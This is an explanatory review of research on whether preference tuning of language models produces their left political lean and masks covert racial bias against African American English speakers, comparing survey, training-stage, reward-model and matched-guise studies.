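# Does preference tuning cause language models' left lean and hide covert racial bias?

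## What is preference tuning, and what did the first study of models' opinions find?

Preference tuning is a stage in the training of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It comes after a model has learned to predict text, and it uses judgements about which of several answers is better to change how the model responds. Since 2023 researchers have suspected that it also moves models' political opinions to the left and hides racial bias. Some tuned models give survey answers closer to those of American liberals than untuned models do. Hofmann and colleagues reported in 2024 that tuned models praised African Americans when asked about them directly, yet judged speakers of African American English harshly. Both suspicions are about cause, so testing them requires knowing how each stage of training changes a model.

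### From base model to chatbot

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage. Developers train a neural network to predict the next word in a huge body of text, much of it from the internet. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. It may follow a question with an answer or with three more questions, since web pages contain both.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), people write good answers to sample requests and developers train the model further on those examples. The model learns the form of a helpful reply, along with whatever opinions and manners the writers put into their answers.

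Preference tuning works from comparisons. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the version that became standard. Paid labelers ranked several outputs for the same request. OpenAI then trained a reward model on the rankings, a separate model that gives any answer a score. The usual formula turns two scores into the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

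P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

A reinforcement learning algorithm called PPO then adjusts the language model so that its answers score well, usually with a penalty for changing it too much from the original. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without using a reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using the model from before this stage as the reference. OpenAI's developer guide recommends DPO for subjective qualities such as tone and politeness.

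These later stages are small compared with pretraining. OpenAI said in 2022 that its procedure used less than 2% of the compute and data that pretraining did, and described the effect as mostly "unlocking" abilities that GPT-3, its base model, already had. The company also acknowledged that the procedure fits a model to the preferences of the labelers and the researchers who instruct them, and that broader groups may not share those preferences.

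### Creating, strengthening and hiding a bias

"Preference tuning makes models biased" can mean at least three things. Tuning might create a clear bias where the base model had none. It might strengthen a bias, so that an answer the base model slightly favoured becomes the one the tuned model gives nearly every time. Or it might hide a bias by teaching the model to avoid certain answers when the subject of a question is obvious, while the old tendency still shows in less direct tests.

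How to fix a political lean depends on where it comes from. Different labelers could remove a lean that labelers created, but they may do little about one that comes from the pretraining text and is sharpened by tuning. A hidden bias will go undetected by the tests that developers are most likely to run.

A clean test of preference tuning's effect starts with one base model, changes only that training stage, and applies the same measure before and after. Testing whether tuning hides bias requires both an obvious measure and an indirect one. Repeating the tuning with different random seeds also helps, because two runs on identical data can produce slightly different models.

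Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, came close to this ideal for cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgement. They chose two open models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, whose original tuning had produced opposite results on some biases. On one test of belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true, tuned T5 scored 0.50 and tuned OLMo −0.32. They then swapped the tuning data, so that each base model also learned from the other's examples, and ran every combination with three seeds. Across 32 biases, models with the same base resembled each other more than models with the same tuning data did, which suggests that the tuning data were not the main source of the biases. The data consisted of example answers rather than preference comparisons, so the experiment tested SFT but not RLHF or DPO.

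In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) tracked bias through the training of one model, OLMo 3 7B, whose developers released a copy after every stage: pretraining, SFT, DPO and a final round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The researchers gave each copy 4,442 requests for an arbitrary choice, such as "Choose a random popular butterfly", and repeated each request 30 times. They counted a request as biased when one answer made up more than 65% of the replies. The share of biased requests rose from 17.8% in the base model to 35.8% after SFT, 46.2% after DPO and 51.5% after the final round of reinforcement learning.

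They also put each request in 30 everyday settings, such as picking a butterfly for a birthday invitation. Biases that survived this rewording rose only from 9.8% of requests in the base model to 12.6% in the final one. Nearly all the overall increase came from answers that depended on the exact wording. Later training therefore made the model repeat itself much more, but most of its stable preferences date from pretraining. Findings about choices like butterflies may not carry over to politics. Even here, the measure was not quite identical across models, because the base model had never learned to chat and was given a plain question-and-answer template. On political issues, *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) found that the OLMo 3 base model already leaned in the same direction as its tuned versions.

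### Measuring a model against public opinion

*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) made the comparison that started the debate, before any of this was available. The study had to use commercial models whose makers disclosed little about training. All nine models are now obsolete, but the study's design and its difficulties are still instructive.

The researchers took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls on subjects from guns and privacy to family life. They used Pew's data for the answers of 60 US demographic groups, and tested four base models and five tuned ones from OpenAI and AI21 Labs. For each question, they recorded the probability a model gave to each answer letter, excluded the option to refuse, and rescaled the rest to add up to one. This gave each model a spread of answers that could be compared with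 a group's.

The alignment score between two spreads of answers, D₁ and D₂, over a set of questions Q is

A(D₁, D₂; Q) = average over the questions in Q of [1 − W(D₁, D₂) / (N − 1)]

N is the number of answer options for a question, and W is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement of probability needed to turn one distribution of answers into the other. Moving all the probability by one answer counts as a distance of 1, so the largest possible distance is N − 1, and dividing by it keeps the score between 0 and 1. The Wasserstein distance suits opinion polls because their answers usually have an order. A model that answers "a fair amount" is closer to people who answer "a great deal" than a model that answers "not at all" is.

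The score can rate a model with no opinion as more representative of a group than a model that always gives the group's most common answer. Suppose 40% of a group choose the first of four ordered answers, 30% the second, 20% the third and 10% the fourth. A model that always chooses the first answer is at a distance of 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.1 × 3 = 1 from the group, so it scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. A model that spreads its probability evenly across the four answers is at a distance of only 0.5, so it scores 0.83.

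Sharpening can also widen the gap between two groups' scores. In this example, the group above is A, and group B has mirror-image views (10/20/30/40). A model that leans slightly towards A (28/26/24/22) scores 0.87 with A and 0.80 with B. If tuning sharpens the model until it always gives its most likely answer, the scores fall to 0.67 and 0.33. The gap is then five times as wide, although the model's most likely answer hasn't changed.

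### The scores

The scores that Santurkar and colleagues published for OpenAI's largest models show much the same pattern. Davinci, a base model, scored 0.773 for agreement with conservatives and 0.774 with liberals. Text-davinci-003, the most heavily tuned, scored 0.683 and 0.721. Agreement fell by 0.090 with conservatives and by 0.053, more than half as much, with liberals. The resulting gap of 0.038 between the two groups is equal to about a ninth of one step on a question with four answers, averaged over the whole survey.

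The table compares these figures with those of other models in the study. The last column shows a check in which the researchers randomized the order of the answer options. Positive gaps mean closer agreement with liberals.

| Model | Training | Conservatives | Liberals | Gap | Gap, shuffled options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (OpenAI) | base | 0.773 | 0.774 | +0.001 | −0.009 |
| text-davinci-001 | SFT | 0.707 | 0.715 | +0.008 | +0.030 |
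| text-davinci-002 | SFT | 0.748 | 0.767 | +0.019 | +0.041 |
| text-davinci-003 | RLHF | 0.683 | 0.721 | +0.038 | +0.047 |
| ada (OpenAI, small) | base | 0.810 | 0.798 | −0.012 | −0.018 |
| text-ada-001 | tuned | 0.707 | 0.696 | −0.011 | −0.005 |
| j1-grande (AI21) | base | 0.800 | 0.786 | −0.014 | −0.010 |
| j1-grande-v2-beta | tuned | 0.780 | 0.788 | +0.008 | −0.017 |

Text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. Its approval of Joe Biden was also above 99%, higher than in any real group of Democrats. When the researchers compared its answers on contentious topics with each group's most common answers, instead of the group's full spread, it matched liberals and moderates well. They described the result as close to a caricature. On religion, however, both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closer to conservatives.

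Other models show the same loss of spread. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) compared models before and after RLHF on two sets of opinion questions. Before RLHF, the models' answers were more evenly spread and closer to people's answers. To test how much of that closeness came from spread alone, the researchers shuffled the labels on each model's answers, which keeps the spread but scrambles the content. Spread explained some of the closeness, though perhaps not all of it.

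### Did tuning cause the shift?

Tuning did not move every model to the left. AI21's tuned model stayed close to the base models. Its gap moved slightly towards liberals with the options in their normal order and slightly towards conservatives with the options shuffled, as one would expect from noise. OpenAI's small tuned model, text-ada-001, also stayed nearer to conservatives. The change in the larger OpenAI models was therefore not an automatic result of tuning. It may have come from the content of their tuning data, their size, or something else that changed.

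Text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 differed from davinci in their pretraining as well as their tuning. A Microsoft moderator quoted OpenAI's index of its models in a reply to Machida (2023), *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?*, on the company's support forum. According to the index, text-davinci-002 was based on code-davinci-002, a model trained on a mixture of text and computer code, and text-davinci-003 was an improvement on text-davinci-002. Santurkar and colleagues did not test code-davinci-002, so the difference between davinci and text-davinci-003 combines the effects of new pretraining and new tuning, and nobody can separate the two from these scores. Text-davinci-001 is a fairer comparison because it belonged to the same GPT-3 family as davinci. It moved towards liberals by 0.007 with the options in their normal order and by 0.039 with them shuffled.

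Only text-davinci-003 is known to have had RLHF, though people often cite the whole study as evidence about it. *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?*, by Scale, the company that supplied the human feedback, explains that text-davinci-002 went through supervised fine-tuning on human-written answers and highly rated model outputs, while text-davinci-003 was trained with PPO against a reward model. Many outsiders got this wrong at the time. One had blamed RLHF for text-davinci-002's odd behaviour for months before posting a correction, *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI had noted only in a footnote that the models it offered to customers used a "similar but slightly different" method.

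Text-davinci-002 already leaned liberal. It showed about half of the shift between davinci and text-davinci-003 when the answer options were in their normal order, and about nine-tenths when they were shuffled. On these figures, reinforcement learning added to the lean but can't be its only source.

RLHF may still have had an indirect part. Human graders had rated every model output in text-davinci-002's training data 7 out of 7, so human preferences shaped the data even though the training method was SFT. In the discussion under *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a commenter quotes Jan Leike of OpenAI, who said the outputs came from "a mix of previously trained models". If some of those models had been through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have learned its effects from their outputs. OpenAI never published enough to settle whether this happened.

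Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, doubted the measurement. They put 25 questions from a US census survey to 43 models and found that many strongly favored whichever answer was labeled A. When the researchers averaged over the possible orders of the options, base models' answers were spread almost evenly, whatever the question. Such a model will seem closest to whichever group's answers are most evenly spread. They found the same pattern on the Pew questions, and suggested that the liberal shift after RLHF "could be an artifact" of such quirks.

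This is convincing for base models. All four in the 2023 study scored highest with moderates, whose answers are the most evenly spread of any ideological group, so davinci's near-tie between liberals and conservatives is poor evidence of balanced views and may reflect no views at all. That also weakens any claim that tuning created the lean, because a test that mostly measures how evenly answers are spread could miss a slight tilt in the base model.

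The objection is weaker for the tuned OpenAI models. The gaps of all three text-davinci models grew when Santurkar and colleagues shuffled the options, and a bias toward the letter A cannot consistently favour liberal answers whose positions are random. Their check used one random order per question, which is cruder than averaging over many. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also report that Llama 2 70B Chat, a large tuned model that had stood out from the pattern, no longer did after averaging. Still, the shuffled scores are direct evidence on the models in dispute, and they favour a real shift.

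### From multiple choice to ordinary use

Hardly anyone uses a chatbot by giving it multiple-choice questions. Santurkar and colleagues acknowledged this and called it an open question whether the liberal lean would appear in conversation. One reason to doubt that it would is that tuned models refused as little as 1–2% of the time in the multiple-choice format, even though developers had encouraged them to avoid taking sides on contentious issues.

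Written answers can even suggest the opposite of multiple-choice results. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) sorted free-text answers to contested questions into "yes", "no" and "both". The Llama 2 base model mostly took one side, but which side varied between attempts. Llama 2 Chat, the tuned version, presented both sides far more often, and did so consistently. Consistency looks like a hardened opinion on a multiple-choice test, but here much of it came from regularly giving both sides.

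The lean also appears outside surveys. *PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in extended role-play, and seven came out left of centre. All eight were finished chatbots, so the result doesn't show which stage of training produced the lean.

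## Does the left lean come from pretraining data, annotators or the reward?

Researchers have looked for the source of the left lean in the text a model learns from, the people who judge its answers, and the reward based on those judgements. Nobody can tell from a finished chatbot's answers where its lean came from. The source is easier to investigate in OLMo 3, because its developers published its training data and intermediate versions.

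### The text

The best evidence that the lean comes from pretraining data is in the September 2026 version of *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*. The researchers sampled documents from each stage of OLMo 3's training and used language models to label them left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. They then compared the positions in the documents with OLMo 3's answers on eight policy issues, including welfare, migration, and law and order.

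| Stage of OLMo 3 | Left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one | Correlation between positions in the data and in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1.8 | 0.92 |
| SFT | 6.3 | 0.96 |
| DPO | 4.5 | 0.93 |

With two older models included, Falcon and Pythia, the average correlation is 0.88.

At every checkpoint, OLMo 3's answers favoured a larger welfare state, more environmental protection and a liberal society, and opposed free-market economic policy and restrictions on migration. Only the strength of these positions changed, though the base model's positions on two of the eight issues were not statistically significant. Positions in the SFT data were clearly stronger than those in the pretraining text on five issues, and positions in the DPO data were clearly stronger on three, so tuning may well have strengthened a lean that came from pretraining.

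The researchers call their result an association, and it doesn't prove that the text caused the answers. Each correlation is based on eight data points. The base model's confidence interval runs from 0.62 to 0.99, which is too wide to show whether the tuned versions follow their data more closely than the base model does. Base models also answer survey questions inconsistently. Pythia gave so many invalid answers that its correlation of 0.66 is not distinguishable from zero.

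The datasets are also too similar for correlations to separate their effects. They lean the same way on every issue, so a model that got its political lean entirely from the SFT data would match the pretraining text almost as well. The base model's answers are therefore better evidence than the correlations, because that model had not yet been trained on the SFT or DPO data.

The counts of left and right documents depend on classification by another language model. In an earlier version of the study, on OLMo 2, the classifier labelled 14.1% of neutral news articles left-leaning and 5.5% right-leaning. Most training text is neutral, so such errors could make a balanced collection look about 2.6 to 1 left-leaning. To address this, the newer version includes a count that doesn't use a classifier, which shows that the web collections contain more news articles from left-leaning outlets than from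 right-leaning ones. Classifier errors also can't easily explain the ratio of 6.3 in the SFT data.

In the earlier version, left-leaning documents came more often from established outlets such as *The Guardian*, and right-leaning ones more often from blogs. Developers filter web text for quality, which may favour newspapers over blogs and so add to the imbalance. In OLMo 2's data, the ratio of left- to right-leaning documents was 2.8 in the broad collection and 3.1 in the filtered one, a small difference in the expected direction.

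### How predictable a party's words are

Since surveys suit base models badly, Lerner and Yvon (2026), in *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties*, did without them. They measured how well a model predicts what parties write and say. Their main measure, perplexity, comes from the probability P that a model gives to a text of L tokens (words or pieces of words):

perplexity = 2^(−log₂ P / L)

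A perplexity of 18 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 18 equally likely ones. Lerner and Yvon tested five base models and their tuned versions, from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 families, on manifestos and parliamentary speeches in 37 languages.

For ten of the languages, they ranked five families of parties using a related measure that adjusts for the number of characters. In each language, a family scored 4 points if its manifestos were the most predictable and 0 if they were the least. With base models, social democrats averaged 3.0 to 3.3 points and nationalists 0.4 to 0.7. Conservatives came second with 2.4 to 2.6, ahead of liberals and parties to the left of the social democrats. Speeches in the European Parliament showed a similar pattern. The perplexity of the Llama 3.1 70B base model was 17.7 for the main centre-left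 group and 17.8 for the main centre-right group, but 19.7 for the radical left and 21.7 for members outside any group.

The pattern divides the mainstream from the margins more than left from right. Tuning barely changed it, as the perplexities of base and tuned models correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 across parties. Lerner and Yvon conclude that unequal treatment of parties stems from pretraining. *The Neutral Mask* (2026), which compares the internals of Llama 3.1 8B before and after tuning, likewise concludes that tuning is shallow and leaves partisan structure intact.

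However, a model can predict a conservative manifesto well and still give liberal answers to a survey. There is also little reason to expect tuning on assistant answers to change how well a model predicts a speech in parliament. The perplexity results show that pretraining has a lasting political effect, but they are much weaker evidence about why chatbots answer questions the way they do.

### The people who judge the answers

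Santurkar and colleagues suspected that the left lean came from the workers who supply the preference judgements. OpenAI reported that the labelers for InstructGPT, an early preference-tuned model, were mostly young and college-educated, with almost none over 65. The tuned models that Santurkar and colleagues tested best matched the opinions of demographically similar groups. Santurkar and colleagues also warned that outsiders did not know who had worked on the commercial models in their study.

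The resemblance is weak evidence even if the workforces were alike. Young graduates also write much of the internet, so pretraining text could produce the same resemblance. A convincing test would change only the raters' politics.

Pofcher, Homan and colleagues (2025) partly addressed this question in *Hope vs. Hate*. They collected YouTube comments on cable news videos about LGBTQ+ issues and had a Republican, a Democrat and an independent label each of 3,750 comments as positive, negative, neutral or irrelevant to the community. Agreement among the three was moderate, at 0.43 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers then trained a separate version of Llama 3 8B on each political group's labels, and these versions disagreed considerably on new comments. Language models without this training agreed more with the liberal raters.

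So raters' politics can pass into a model. But the models in this experiment were classifiers that learned to label comments on a divisive subject, where the raters' views directly affected the labels. Most judgements in preference tuning are about whether an answer is helpful, often on a subject like a recipe or a spreadsheet. The experiment doesn't show how much of the raters' politics passes into a model through those judgements.

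*Value Drifts* (2025) suggests that preference tuning may have little effect on models' values. The researchers tuned models on UltraFeedback, a widely used set of preference comparisons, with PPO, DPO and SimPO. None of these methods moved the models' values much on the three topics they report. The choice of supervised fine-tuning (SFT) data mattered more. Models trained on WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, ended up with different values from those trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic examples. In the Alpaca data, 67% of the sampled answers supported the position in question, while 72.3% of those in WildChat were neutral.

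If this holds more widely, the people who rank answers matter less than the people or models that write the examples. That would fit OLMo 3, whose SFT data are more lopsided than its DPO data. Annotators could still matter, because a preference dataset with sharper political disagreements might have a larger effect than UltraFeedback did.

### The reward

A reward model can lean politically in a way no annotator intended. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tested three open reward models trained on ordinary preference data. They used 13,855 pairs of political statements written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic, with similar style and length. All three models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. The gap was widest in the largest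 model, although the models also differed in their training data and methods.

Fulay and colleagues then tried to remove subjective preferences from the training. They trained reward models, built from base models of three sizes, only to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets: science questions, claims drawn from Wikipedia, questions that invite common misconceptions, and simple facts written by language models. They searched the datasets for political content, found it in about 2% of one and under 1% of the others, and removed it. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the reward model still scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones.

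The lean may come from style. If false statements in the training data contained more negations, for instance, and right-leaning statements did too, a reward model could penalize both for their negations. Fulay and colleagues tested this with a simple model that uses only runs of up to three words. It reproduced the lean for the facts written by language models but not for the other three datasets.

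The results by topic do not fit well with another explanation, that models trained on truth lean left because the left is right about more things. The additional left skew in the truth-trained models was small and statistically insignificant on climate change, where scientific consensus is strongest. It was largest on labour unions, where the dispute is mostly about values. On taxes, both kinds of reward model favoured the right-leaning statements.

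A later paper, *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), helps explain this result. Researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, a Google chat model, on narrow subjects and then gave it 159 questions, each with a left-coded and a right-coded answer. The original model chose the left-coded answer 38.6% of the time, so not every test finds a left lean. Training on classical music lowered that share to 26.2%, while popular music raised it to 43.5%. Scores on control questions about hobbies and practical skills hardly changed.

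A base model learns from its text which tastes, tones and habits of mind go with which politics, so training that rewards one of these can shift the others. On this account, tuning on facts can produce a political lean without any political examples, but only because pretraining supplied the association. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) supports this idea for values in general. Differences between reward models persisted through preference training, regardless of the source and amount of preference data.

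Fulay's result has two weaknesses. A language model wrote the test statements, and it may have made the left-leaning ones more agreeable or better argued. Scores for bare political statements are also weak evidence about RLHF, where the reward model compares a language model's own answers to a request. If those answers are all balanced, a preference for left-leaning statements has little effect on which answer scores highest.

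Survey questions give a rather different picture of reward models. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, put Pew's questions to seven open reward models and scored every possible answer. A standard formula turned the scores r into probabilities:

P(answer) = e^(r of that answer) / sum of e^r over all answers

Elle then compared the result with the answers of demographic groups, using the same alignment score as Santurkar and colleagues. The result best matched the answers of people from the American South with less formal education, who don't fit the profile of a young liberal graduate. On average, groups with more extreme political views matched poorly.

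Both studies tested the reward model UltraRM, so different models can't fully explain why their results differ. The difference in measures probably matters more. When several answers have similar scores, Elle's formula gives them almost equal probability, which can make a reward model look moderate for the same reason that base models do. Fulay and colleagues checked only which of two statements scored higher, which is closer to how RLHF uses a reward model. Their method is better for testing the direction of a lean, although the statements they used are less trustworthy than Elle's material.

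### Is a left lean inevitable?

Hagendorff (2025), in *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models*, argues that the lean follows from the goals of training rather than from a fault in the data, annotators or reward. Developers want models to be helpful, harmless and honest. In practice, harmlessness means avoiding hate speech, exclusion and unfair treatment, which are central concerns of progressive ethics. Honesty means following the evidence on subjects such as climate change and vaccines, where denial is more common on the far right. On this view, a model that meets these goals must lean left, and researchers who call the lean a defect are arguing against alignment.

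Honesty could plausibly explain a left lean on some questions. A model can't be honest about the climate and also neutral between people who accept the science and people who reject it. But honesty does little to determine the right level of tax, the size of the army or the value of labour unions, and surveys include many such questions.

Harmlessness doesn't settle disputes like the one over abortion either, because people on both sides appeal to harm. Opponents of abortion regard it as a grave harm, and opponents of abortion bans say the same of the bans. Developers have to decide which harms count. Hagendorff concedes something close to this when he describes a possible "right-wing alignment" that would give weight to community, authority and sacredness, values that he says current alignment work does not consider. If developers could choose those values and don't, the lean results from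 their choice and isn't inevitable.

Hagendorff notes that Elon Musk's company xAI presents its model Grok as an "anti-woke" alternative. Yet judges in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) classed 20.4% of Grok's responses as liberal and 13.4% as conservative, a net liberal lean of 7.0 percentage points, compared with 6.3 for the GPT responses. Apparently a lab can try to counter a liberal lean and still produce a model that has one. But Grok leaned conservative on war and military topics, where every other model leaned liberal, so the direction of the lean on a given subject can differ between models.

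Hagendorff also attributes the lean to post-training (everything after pretraining) and doubts that models simply absorb it from the internet. OLMo 3's base model is evidence against this view, though it is only one model.

### Following a model through training

Comparing a model's political bias before and after tuning works only if the base model can answer the test questions. To help with this, Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, showed each model how a real member of the Swiss parliament had answered 60 policy questions and asked it to predict that member's answer to one more. They repeated this for 192 members and measured the model's bias as the difference between the average predicted share of "yes" answers and the true share.

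Tuning barely changed the average size of the bias in Llama 3.1 70B, from 9.2 percentage points to 9.4, but it changed the bias on some individual questions a great deal. The base model overestimated agreement that a parent should stay home full-time with a child by 21.0 points, and the tuned model underestimated it by 26.5. On the free market and on redistribution, the bias moved by less than four points. This pattern would be unexpected if the lean came only from pretraining or only from tuning. The method did not work for every base model, since an early OLMo base model answered "no" to everything.

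Two other studies of OLMo 3 examined non-political preferences. Vo and colleagues, who traced most stable preferences in arbitrary choices to pretraining, also compared the SFT model's favourite answers with the base model's. The favourites matched in 62.3% of cases among the SFT model's most stable biases, and in 20.7% among the biases that depended most on wording.

By contrast, Nguyen (2026), in *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, found a preference in OLMo 3.1 32B that appeared only after DPO. In the test prompt, a user says that a coin flip will decide between a harmless task and a harmful one, and the text stops just before the result. A model with no preference should treat heads and tails as equally likely. The base model and the SFT version did so, but the DPO version gave a higher probability to whichever side led to the harmless task.

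The preference never appeared in OLMo 3 32B Think, a sister model trained for reasoning, although it also went through DPO. Its preference data contrasted a stronger reasoner's output with a weaker one's, whereas the chat model's data compared answers in conversation. The content of the comparisons evidently mattered more than the training method.

In OLMo 3, the political direction was present in the base model, but the preference for harmless tasks appeared only with DPO. This counts against the version of the inevitability argument in which learning to be harmless creates the left lean, since the two should then appear together. The comparison is rough because the political study used a 7B model and the coin-flip study used 32B models, and because a preference about tasks is only one part of harmlessness.

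The study that conflicts most with the pretraining account is about international politics. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) gave seven base models and their chat versions 79 short scenarios about disputes between two countries, such as the downing of a military aircraft. They asked which country had acted more justifiably and which less, and swapped the countries' roles and names. They based their main results on the 31 scenarios where the answers were most consistent.

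The base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral about China, while the chat version favoured China at odds of about 18 to 1. Post-training made the models more favourable to China for three of the four Chinese developers and less favourable for all three Western ones. Six of the seven model families therefore shifted in the direction one would expect from the developer's home country, though with so few families this could be chance. Only Qwen ended up strongly favouring China.

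The study's title overstates what its design can show. Bladon and Bent did not examine annotators, and they compared base models with finished chat models, so the change could have come from supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning or both. They also acknowledge that a base model may have a preference that a forced choice does not reveal.

That last possibility is one way to reconcile their result with OLMo 3's, but not the only one. Views about particular countries may come from a different source than views about welfare or migration. A developer in China has legal and commercial reasons to control what its chatbot says about China, and can write training examples to do so. The left lean can arise without anyone intending it, because the pretraining text already leans left. But in Qwen, post-training produced a strong political preference that the base model did not show, so even if pretraining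 data explains one model's lean, it may not explain another's.

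## Does preference tuning hide racial bias and leave it in place?

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) argued that preference tuning with human feedback makes models speak well of African Americans without removing the hostile associations the models learned in pretraining. They distinguished overt bias, which appears when a prompt names a group, from covert bias, which appears when the prompt only hints at the group. They used dialect as the hint, comparing texts in African American English (AAE), which many African Americans speak, with texts in Standardized American English (SAE).

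### How matched guise probing works

Sociolinguists study attitudes to dialects by playing people recordings and asking what the speakers are like. Hofmann and colleagues adapted this "matched guise" technique to language models.

The test begins with two texts that mean the same thing. One AAE tweet in the study starts "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and the reason follows: "cus they be feelin too real". The SAE version has "I am so happy" and "because they feel too real". The researchers put each text into the same prompt, such as "a person who says [the tweet] tends to be", and recorded the probability that the model gave to a particular adjective as the next word. Nothing in the prompt mentions race. The association score for an adjective x is

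q(x) = average over all pairs of log [P(x after the AAE text) / P(x after the SAE text)]

A positive score means the model associates the adjective more with AAE than with SAE, and a negative score means the opposite. If "lazy" has a probability of 2% after the AAE text and 1% after the SAE text, that pair contributes log 2, or about 0.69.

Hofmann and colleagues used 2,019 pairs and several prompt wordings. They also compared unrelated tweets in the two dialects, which is closer to real use but lets differences in topic affect the score. They then combined the two sets of results. To measure overt bias, they replaced the tweets with the words "Black" and "White".

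### What the models associated with AAE

The adjectives came from the Princeton Trilogy, a series of studies begun in 1933 in which Americans picked the traits they thought typical of ethnic groups. Hofmann and colleagues tested 12 models: ten versions of the older GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5, plus GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

When the prompt named race, GPT-4 associated African Americans most with the adjectives "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant". When the prompt contained African American English (AAE), the top adjectives were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". The models' covert stereotypes were more negative than any the Princeton studies had recorded in people.

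The bias also affected simulated decisions. In one experiment, the only evidence against a defendant was a tweet, and the models chose to convict 68.7% of the time when it was in AAE and 62.1% when it was in SAE. In another, the prompt said that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, and the models chose a death sentence over a life sentence in 27.7% of cases with AAE and 22.8% with SAE. They also matched AAE speakers to less prestigious jobs. The trial results show that dialect can change a model's decision when it has little other information, but they don't predict how large the effect would be in real trials, which involve more evidence.

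Hofmann and colleagues tested the models on Appalachian English and on text containing random errors. They concluded that neither a general bias against dialects nor a bias against non-standard text could adequately explain the stereotypes.

Of the twelve models, only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had been trained with human feedback. The other ten were covertly biased too, so preference tuning can't be the only source of the bias. A gap between overt and covert bias can also appear without preference tuning. RoBERTa and T5 had no human feedback, yet their overt stereotypes were more positive than any recorded from people. Hofmann and colleagues suggest that when developers filter pretraining text, they remove much of the openly racist material and leave the subtler kind.

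### The comparison behind the masking claim

Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5 to find out what human feedback does. They used people's ratings to score each model's top five adjectives for favourability, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| | GPT-3 (davinci) | GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-003) |
|---|---|---|
| Top adjectives when the prompt names race | aggressive, loud, radical, musical, lazy | brilliant, passionate, musical, imaginative, artistic |
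| Overt favourability | −0.22 | 1.05 |
| Top adjectives for AAE text | dirty, ignorant, stupid, loud, lazy | lazy, aggressive, dirty, rude, suspicious |
| Covert favourability | −1.15 | −1.03 |

The journal article gives GPT-3's overt score as 0.221, apparently missing a minus sign. The preprint, *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024), gives −0.221, which fits the test statistic in both versions.

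The overt improvement is large and statistically clear (p < .001), while the covert change is small and could easily be chance (p = .6). The gap therefore widened because overt bias fell. The article also says that models trained with human feedback show stronger covert prejudice, but this comparison doesn't support that. A separate measure of how strongly the models showed the stereotypes of 1933 rose from 0.153 to 0.187 for AAE text, which could also easily be chance (p = .3).

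The comparison also does not show that covert bias stayed the same. Each average comes from only nine prompts, and the 95% confidence interval for the change in covert favourability, calculated from the published figures, is roughly −0.3 to +0.6, so a moderate improvement could have gone undetected.

These two models differ in pretraining as well as in human feedback, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, although Hofmann and colleagues treat it as if it does. The models in Santurkar and colleagues' political comparison also differed in pretraining.

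### Tuning one model and testing it again

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, avoided this problem by doing the tuning themselves. They applied three methods to the base model Llama 3 8B: DPO; ORPO, a related method that needs no reference model; and RLOO, a form of reinforcement learning that uses a reward model. The preference data came from Anthropic's collection for training helpful and harmless assistants. They used matched guise probing before and after tuning.

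Under all three methods, the traits' covert scores relative to each other changed little, while the overt pattern changed more. After DPO, the trait scores for matched pairs rose by 0.175 on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.031. Almost every trait, good or bad, moved towards AAE by a similar amount, so the traits' order hardly changed. When the prompt named race, the scores fell by 0.365 on average, and the change varied far more between traits, with a standard deviation of 0.232. The contrast is less clear for tweets with different meanings, where the average barely changed but the standard deviation was 0.201, so some traits must have shifted considerably.

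Barnhart and colleagues also tried longer training, two other preference datasets and a different base model, Mistral 7B. None of these changed the covert pattern much. Even translating the preference data into AAE left it largely intact. Supervised fine-tuning before DPO made the associations more resistant to change.

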